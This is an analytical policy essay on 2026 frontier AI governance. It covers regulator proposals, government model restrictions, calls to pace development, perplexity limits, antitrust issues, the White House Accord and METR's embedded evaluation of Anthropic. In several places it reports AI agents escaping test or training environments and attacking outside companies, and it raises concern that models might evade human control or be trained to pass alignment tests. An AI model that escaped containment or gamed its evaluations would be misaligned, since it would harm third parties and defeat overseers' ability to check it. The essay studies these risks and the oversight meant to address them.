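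Amodei wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterpart to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI in place of slower methods. AI might predict whether a compound is toxic, so that companies don't have to test it on several animal species. It might also choose the dose, or simulate some of the patients who would otherwise receive a placebo. Agencies could also rely more on surrogate endpoints, such as a change in a blood test, when waiting to see whether patients survive would take years. These are mostly changes to trials, which is sensible because trials take up most of the seven or eight years, while the FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within about a year of receiving it.

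Both halves of his position can rest on the principle that scrutiny should match the danger. Drug regulators assume that most candidate drugs will fail, and about nine in ten of those that enter human trials still do. If AI greatly improved that rate, the assumption would be out of date. Frontier models, by contrast, faced no federal safety law, so even a strict proposal would not add to existing federal safety requirements. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a biological weapon built with a model's help harms people who never had anything to do with the model.

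If the FDA cannot keep up with drug development that AI has accelerated, it is not obvious how a new agency would keep up with AI itself, which changes faster. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by limiting the agency to four risks and letting private evaluators do the testing. The agency would still have fixed procedures in a field that changes every few months, and Amodei criticizes the FDA for the same problem.

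Amodei also trusts AI more in one half of the essay than in the other. He wants outsiders to test AI systems, but a regulator that accepts a model's prediction of toxicity is relying on the same kind of system. Plausible predictions in medicine have been badly wrong before. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A large trial found in 1989 that patients who took them died more often than patients on a placebo. An AI trained on the medical literature of the time might well have recommended them. Amodei does say that agencies should adopt the new methods once they work, but for a while agencies will only be able to tell whether they work by running the old trials alongside them.

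Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since drug companies buy its models, and Amodei's essay thanks Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan for comments on a draft. But Amodei also calls in the essay for rules that would cost Anthropic money, so self-interest only partly explains his position.

### What the government did

President Trump signed an order on frontier models on 2 June, the day OpenAI published its blueprint. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The scheme is voluntary and covers only one of Amodei's four risks.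 The order states that nothing in the section establishing the scheme authorises "mandatory governmental licensing".

The government went much further ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way past the safeguards.

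The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given it the power it was already using. Mayer Brown called the worldwide licence requirement "without precedent". One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive cancelled. On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

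Anthropic had publicly called for the government to have the power to block models, but it objected when the government used such a power. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that the state should be able to stop unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that the directive met none of those conditions. Anthropic said the technique it had seen exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

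The objection is consistent with Anthropic's framework, which would have required a finding by the company or an evaluator, equal treatment and a quick appeal. It is harder to judge whether the objection was right about the danger, because the government never published the letter or its evidence. The case also raises a problem for the framework, because an agency that could act only on completed reports might have had to wait for one if a real and serious weakness had turned up a few days after release. Anthropic suggests temporary orders for imminent catastrophes, and this case is a good argument for including them.

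Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but wrote that this sort of process should not "become the long-term default", a remark quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and by 8 July the administration had lifted the restrictions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

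An administration that had ruled out licensing was therefore giving companies permission one model at a time, with no published standard, no deadline and no appeal except a lawsuit. In its defence, it believed it faced an urgent threat, Congress had given it no better tool, and both episodes were over within three weeks. The interventions also gave the companies a selfish reason to want a proper regulator, because they could plan for a predictable test more easily than for a letter sent on a Friday evening. In a July post, Lehane asked for "a consistent and repeatable approach". This motive cannot explain OpenAI's June blueprint, which came before either intervention, but it may partly explain the warm response to Hassabis's plan in July.

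The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It then declined to publish the framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. It is harder to see why a small laboratory should not know the timetable, or which of its competitors would get early access to the best models.

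Several bills in Congress would write some of this into law. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make federal access compulsory but would not require approval before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. In September Altman said he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after he testified in 2023. He thought it had not done so because AI moves fast and people struggle to "regulate the right things and not slow down innovation", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). That is probably part of the explanation. Another part is that when senators asked him in 2025 about requiring approval before release, he said it would be disastrous.

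## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development

The regulators that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis proposed in the summer of 2026 would mostly check models that companies had already built. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement raising a different worry, that new models might soon arrive faster than anyone could check them. The statement was titled "Pacing the Frontier" and is reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

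### Who signed, and what it cost them

Amodei signed the statement, along with four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz did not list Altman among the prominent signers, but Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that one of the nonprofits that helped organise it was Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before.

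The signers were a small minority of the workforce. A count quoted by Mowshowitz, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 signatures, about a quarter of them (267) anonymous. The list is better evidence that people at the top of these companies were worried than that most of their staff were.

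The signers also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Dean Ball, who was wary of a central regulator, had joined OpenAI by then. He signed because he thought having no plan was negligent, though he didn't know whether anyone would ever need one.

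Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer who signed, answered the charge of regulatory capture by writing that everyone he knew on the list was sincere (*Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, 2026). That is believable, but sincere employees cannot commit their employers, and the request required no sacrifice from the employers. Pressure for something more demanding grew in September, when the lead sponsors of the three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories themselves to slow down together. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

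### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei's first claim was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI. The evidence for this was mixed at the time. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan noted that Anthropic's own measurements suggested a faster trend, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. The claim looks stronger now because OpenAI published internal figures in November that showed a steep acceleration in 2026.

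His second reason was that a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment that July and attacked outside companies. Amodei accepted that the damage was minimal but worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He thought every company should act as if the failure had been its own.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company) nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law prevented such agreements. Third, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which somewhat reduces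 its secrecy but doesn't slow its development.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

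This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about government. A pause in 2023 could have given officials time to hire staff, work out how to inspect data centres and begin talks with China, none of which required a more capable model. Amodei himself argued in June 2026 that legislatures take years to act.

Altman replied the day the essay appeared, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to bring in embedded evaluators too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk, Hassabis and Nadella also agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did not, according to Parekh (2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

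### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei set out what he wanted in law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company would assess a new frontier model's risks every time it began training the model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
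2. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait.
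5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Federal law would mostly be a floor, not a ceiling, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits.

The November plan is much stronger than the framework Anthropic published in June. The June framework dealt mainly with models at or after release, and one version would have barred the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The November plan covers what a company does with a model before anyone outside the company has seen it, which is the stage when the danger would arise if AI were improving itself.

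The waiting period is the newest of the five ideas. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. Under a 60-day wait, it could sell the model that day if the model had passed its tests, and could use it for safety research. But until 30 April, the people designing the next model would have to work with the previous model. This would give the company two months to study the new model before using it to help design the next one.

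Much depends on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". A company could improve a model in many small steps, none of them significant, and never have to wait. An evaluator inside the company might notice this, but somebody would still have to decide when the small steps together count as significant.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published a shorter proposal on the same day. They wanted the laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

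Reece (2026) distinguished the two proposals in *Today's AI safety posts*, writing that Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's founders were more concerned with how far ahead of people it gets. The founders reasoned that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wanted exactly what its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. A waiting period does not address this risk, because a company that waits 90 days between models will still eventually build an AI that is far beyond human understanding.

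OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented these limits as a condition for continuing to build smarter AI. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. But they did not propose a number for the first limit, a body to check it or a penalty for breaking it. Amodei's plan is also vague about capability levels, but it specifies who would have the power to stop a company.

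#### How perplexity works

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested limiting how much AI capability grows each year, but did not explain how to measure that growth. OpenAI now has a candidate measure in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models.

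A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a sentence continues with two particular tokens. An older model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Multiplying them gives 1/16, the square root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a newer model gave both tokens a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2. For a text of N tokens the formula is

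perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and 1 would mean perfect prediction.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2. These differences are small compared with the changes in what the models could do, so a limit would have to be set very precisely.

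Perplexity is a useful measure because it is a single number that changes smoothly, and a company can calculate it during training, long before release. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it showed competitors where OpenAI stood.

Perplexity has several problems as the basis for a binding limit. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI calculated its scores on its own internal source code. Other companies would need a common test text, so a model that had already seen that text in training would score too well. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which makes scores per token hard to compare. OpenAI says that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, although reasoning adds a great deal to what a model can do. A perplexity limit could therefore miss the same later stage of training that older compute thresholds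 missed. OpenAI's founders want to limit AI relative to humans, but perplexity provides no natural point of comparison, because people are already far worse than language models at guessing the next token.

### Why each company may race

Both proposals depend on the claim that no company can safely slow down alone. The July signers blamed "intense competitive pressure", and Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must slow down or race. The numbers show how much each company values each outcome.

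| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

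A law can change this by making racing expensive. Suppose any company that races loses 2 points in fines.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

With the fine in place, each company does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. Neither has to trust its rival, and since both slow down, no one pays the fine. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone.

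The fine works only if regulators are likely to catch companies that cheat. If they caught only half of the companies that raced, the expected fine would be 1 point, and companies would do equally well by racing or slowing. That is a good reason for Amodei to have put embedded evaluators first in his plan, since a limit on progress does little if nobody can see what happens inside the laboratories.

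The first table also assumes that a company gets its best result, 4, when it races alone, which fits poorly with the leaders' warnings. A company that believed racing ahead might end in catastrophe for everyone might value that result at only 2. It would then prefer to slow down if it was confident that its rival would too. Both companies racing would still be a stable outcome, because neither would want to slow down alone, but a promise that each could verify might be enough to get both to slow down. The more seriously the chief executives take their warnings, the less they should need a law to force them to slow down, because they should be able to achieve more by letting each other's inspectors into their laboratories.

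In practice there are more than two companies, they value these outcomes differently, and some are in China. A company that doubts the danger will race whatever the others promise, so the case for a law is stronger than in a two-player game where both companies fear the danger.

### The antitrust problem

Any private agreement to slow down could also violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between two companies to postpone better models is much like an agreement between two manufacturers to make fewer cars. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies can generally set safety standards together, but an agreement on when to train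 or release a model is much riskier legally.

Soon after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had said in April that he wanted American AI to dominate without unlawful collaboration among companies (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

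In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's AI company), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow development. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported their claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs based their complaint on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that several executives said they favoured it. But the risk of such a suit might lead a company's lawyers to advise it against discussing a slowdown publicly.

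AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). From the other side of politics, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

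The suspicion is reasonable because training runs are very expensive, and companies that all agreed to hold fewer of them would save money while their customers waited longer for better products. Executives who meet to discuss release dates can also discuss prices. It is unsettled whether the companies need an antitrust exemption at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could distinguish genuine, narrowly drawn safety cooperation from a cartel.

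Amodei's November plan mostly avoids the problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not need to agree with one another. OpenAI's plan, as written, calls for an agreement among the laboratories, so it would need either an exemption or a government willing to make the agreement a rule.

### Could a company simply stop?

A company worried about the race could simply leave it, and Anthropic has taken a small step in that direction. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. It paused general release of new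 frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the forecasters thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed. If Anthropic followed the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

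These figures partly support Amodei's claim that one company cannot do much alone. They measure the delay but not any safety improvements Anthropic makes during it, which were its purpose. They also cover only the postponement of one training run, not a halt to research. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, so both companies have shown that they can pause some of their work voluntarily.

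It is also unclear how much Anthropic sacrificed. Amodei pointed out that six weeks is a long time when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss.

Amodei's deeper reason for staying in the race is a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a leading company's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that this was a bad bargain if Anthropic's own standards were still far too low, and noted that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place. If a company could do most of the good from slightly behind,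 it has less excuse for pushing the frontier forward.

### China, concentrated power and who decides

The usual objection to any slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. The AI Futures Project estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The delay would be limited because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. On those numbers, the United States could adopt Amodei's rule and probably keep a lead, but it would have little room for a longer slowdown.

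Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and he supports three bills in Congress for that purpose. The controls may gain time, but they also make his third step harder, because Chinese leaders could reasonably object to slowing down with a country that is trying to keep them behind. The payoff table also applies to the two governments, except that no higher authority can fine them. They have begun with a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised.

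Another objection is that pacing would leave a few companies in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Mark Zuckerberg argued more generally in July 2024 that publishing models' weights would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Fist and Khan raise a related concern. Developers already seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before the public gets them, and faster progress would make that gap more important.

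Whether pacing helps or hurts the leading companies depends on what slows down. If they keep training better models but delay their release, as Anthropic's pause on releases could allow, the gap between them and everyone else widens. If a limit slows the leaders' training instead, rivals get a chance to catch up, which an incumbent seeking protection would not want. This does not resolve Sacks's separate complaint about the fixed costs of compliance.

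The payoff table also leaves out the public, who have the most at stake. Slower progress might save them from a catastrophe, but it might also delay treatments they need. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes that delay seriously. Fist and Khan think the delay need not be long, because companies could move people and computing power from automating AI research to applying existing AI in other fields. This is plausible, but companies would need a reason to make the switch.

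Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and Amodei wrote that society must have a say. But so far the companies have supplied the proposed limits, the measure and the evidence that limits are necessary. Hanley and Rao's distrust of the exemption makes the most sense here, because if executives settle the pace in private talks, even sincere executives will be weighing the risks and benefits for people who never chose them to do so. Amodei's plan at least sends the question to Congress, which can replace his numbers with its own.

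### Those who want a halt

Some critics consider slowing down far too little. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he wrote that 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and repeated that the driver must stop the car. He supposed that only six more generations of Claude might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

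Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, had made a similar complaint about the July statement. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that engineers would immediately close a bridge if they disagreed in this way about its safety. Unlike closing a bridge, pausing AI development could lead a rival to build something worse, but Soares is right that even the lower estimate would be intolerable in any other industry.

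The AI Futures Project's more detailed plan is for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing. The group believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so a lead of a few months cannot be enough.

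Anthropic once sounded closer to this position than Amodei does now. On 4 June, according to Axios, the company became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that he still considered a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The two statements are compatible if Anthropic wanted the world to be able to pause AI development but didn't want a pause yet, much as the July signers did. Amodei also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But some of his reasons for opposing a pause don't apply to the kind Anthropic had raised. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which is a good objection to a pause by the United States alone but not to a verified one that included China. If a pause is infeasible because no mechanism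 exists to verify it, that is an argument for building one. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be made safe, count against even a global pause. They rest on a confidence about safety that his critics don't share, and a Chinese official deciding whether to help build the mechanism might wonder whether Anthropic ever intended to use it.

His case for pacing also supports a pause more than he acknowledges. If safety researchers can learn as much from current models as he says, they could study them for a year while nobody trained a better one. He needs to show that the rest of the world would not use that year to overtake.

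On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Less than two months earlier, consumers had sued four of the same companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

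The warnings are awkward for the companies, because it is hard to tell a judge that a danger is far-fetched after telling Congress that it is real. But a warning that a technology could be catastrophic does not prove that a particular company is breaking the law, and a judge may well think that halting an industry is a decision for a legislature. If the suit succeeded because of those statements, other chief executives would also have a reason to stop making them.

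## Voluntary commitments: the White House Accord and outside evaluators

When Amodei and OpenAI's founders proposed limits on AI development in November 2026, no federal law required their companies to admit an outside evaluator or auditor. But the companies had promised to do so. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

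### What the six companies promised

The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports.

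The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. No developer yet knows how to guarantee that this won't happen again, so an auditor could check a company's efforts to prevent it but could hardly certify that they had succeeded.

Suppose the company with the model that finds software flaws hires an auditor, who concludes in February that the company's controls don't work. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes them. If the company doesn't, it can still release the model on 1 March. It would owe no fine, no official could use the accord to stop the release, and the company would not have to tell the public what the auditor found.

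The White House has since added deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), it said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. It also said that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start a month before they have a common standard to apply. Andreessen Horowitz raised the same problem about SB 1047's audits in 2024.

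Some of the companies had already offered most of what the accord asked. On 12 September, Amodei and Altman had promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models in a pilot that began in February, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Meta, which rejects any review before release, could sign because the accord doesn't require one. This doesn't prove that the companies drafted the text, since a president who opposed new AI rules would have wanted an undemanding accord anyway.

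The companies' influence over the next stage is clearer, because they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that this arrangement leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The signing left open whether the accord was a step towards law or a replacement for it. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

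### What METR could see at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to that of employees. Six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

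Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company works with outside evaluators. Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture too, though on narrower terms than METR's.

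METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November. It had investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, which matters because Amodei's case for pacing began with the claim that AI progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

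METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. When it included other developers' models in its main measure, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. These results are highly uncertain, but they support Amodei's claim, and METR does not profit if Congress believes him.

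METR also showed some independence by disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

The redactions are a more serious problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it had taken out confidential details that might help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for a company that wants the field to slow down, since a detailed account of how it sped up its research would help rivals do the same. But the same reason could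 justify hiding almost any valuable trade secret. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it did so.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is harder in this field than in accounting. Ajeya Cotra had warned in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was getting ahead of the science. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the developer trained the model to pass it. METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers cannot propose a better one without seeing that evidence.

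### Where the bank-examiner comparison fails

In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Anthropic later likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, stations examiners at the largest American banks. Like METR's staff, they see internal records and talk to employees every week.

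The examiners also have legal powers. They may inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. The bank cannot make them leave. METR has none of these powers, and Anthropic could end its access.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this and several other objections. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. It also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

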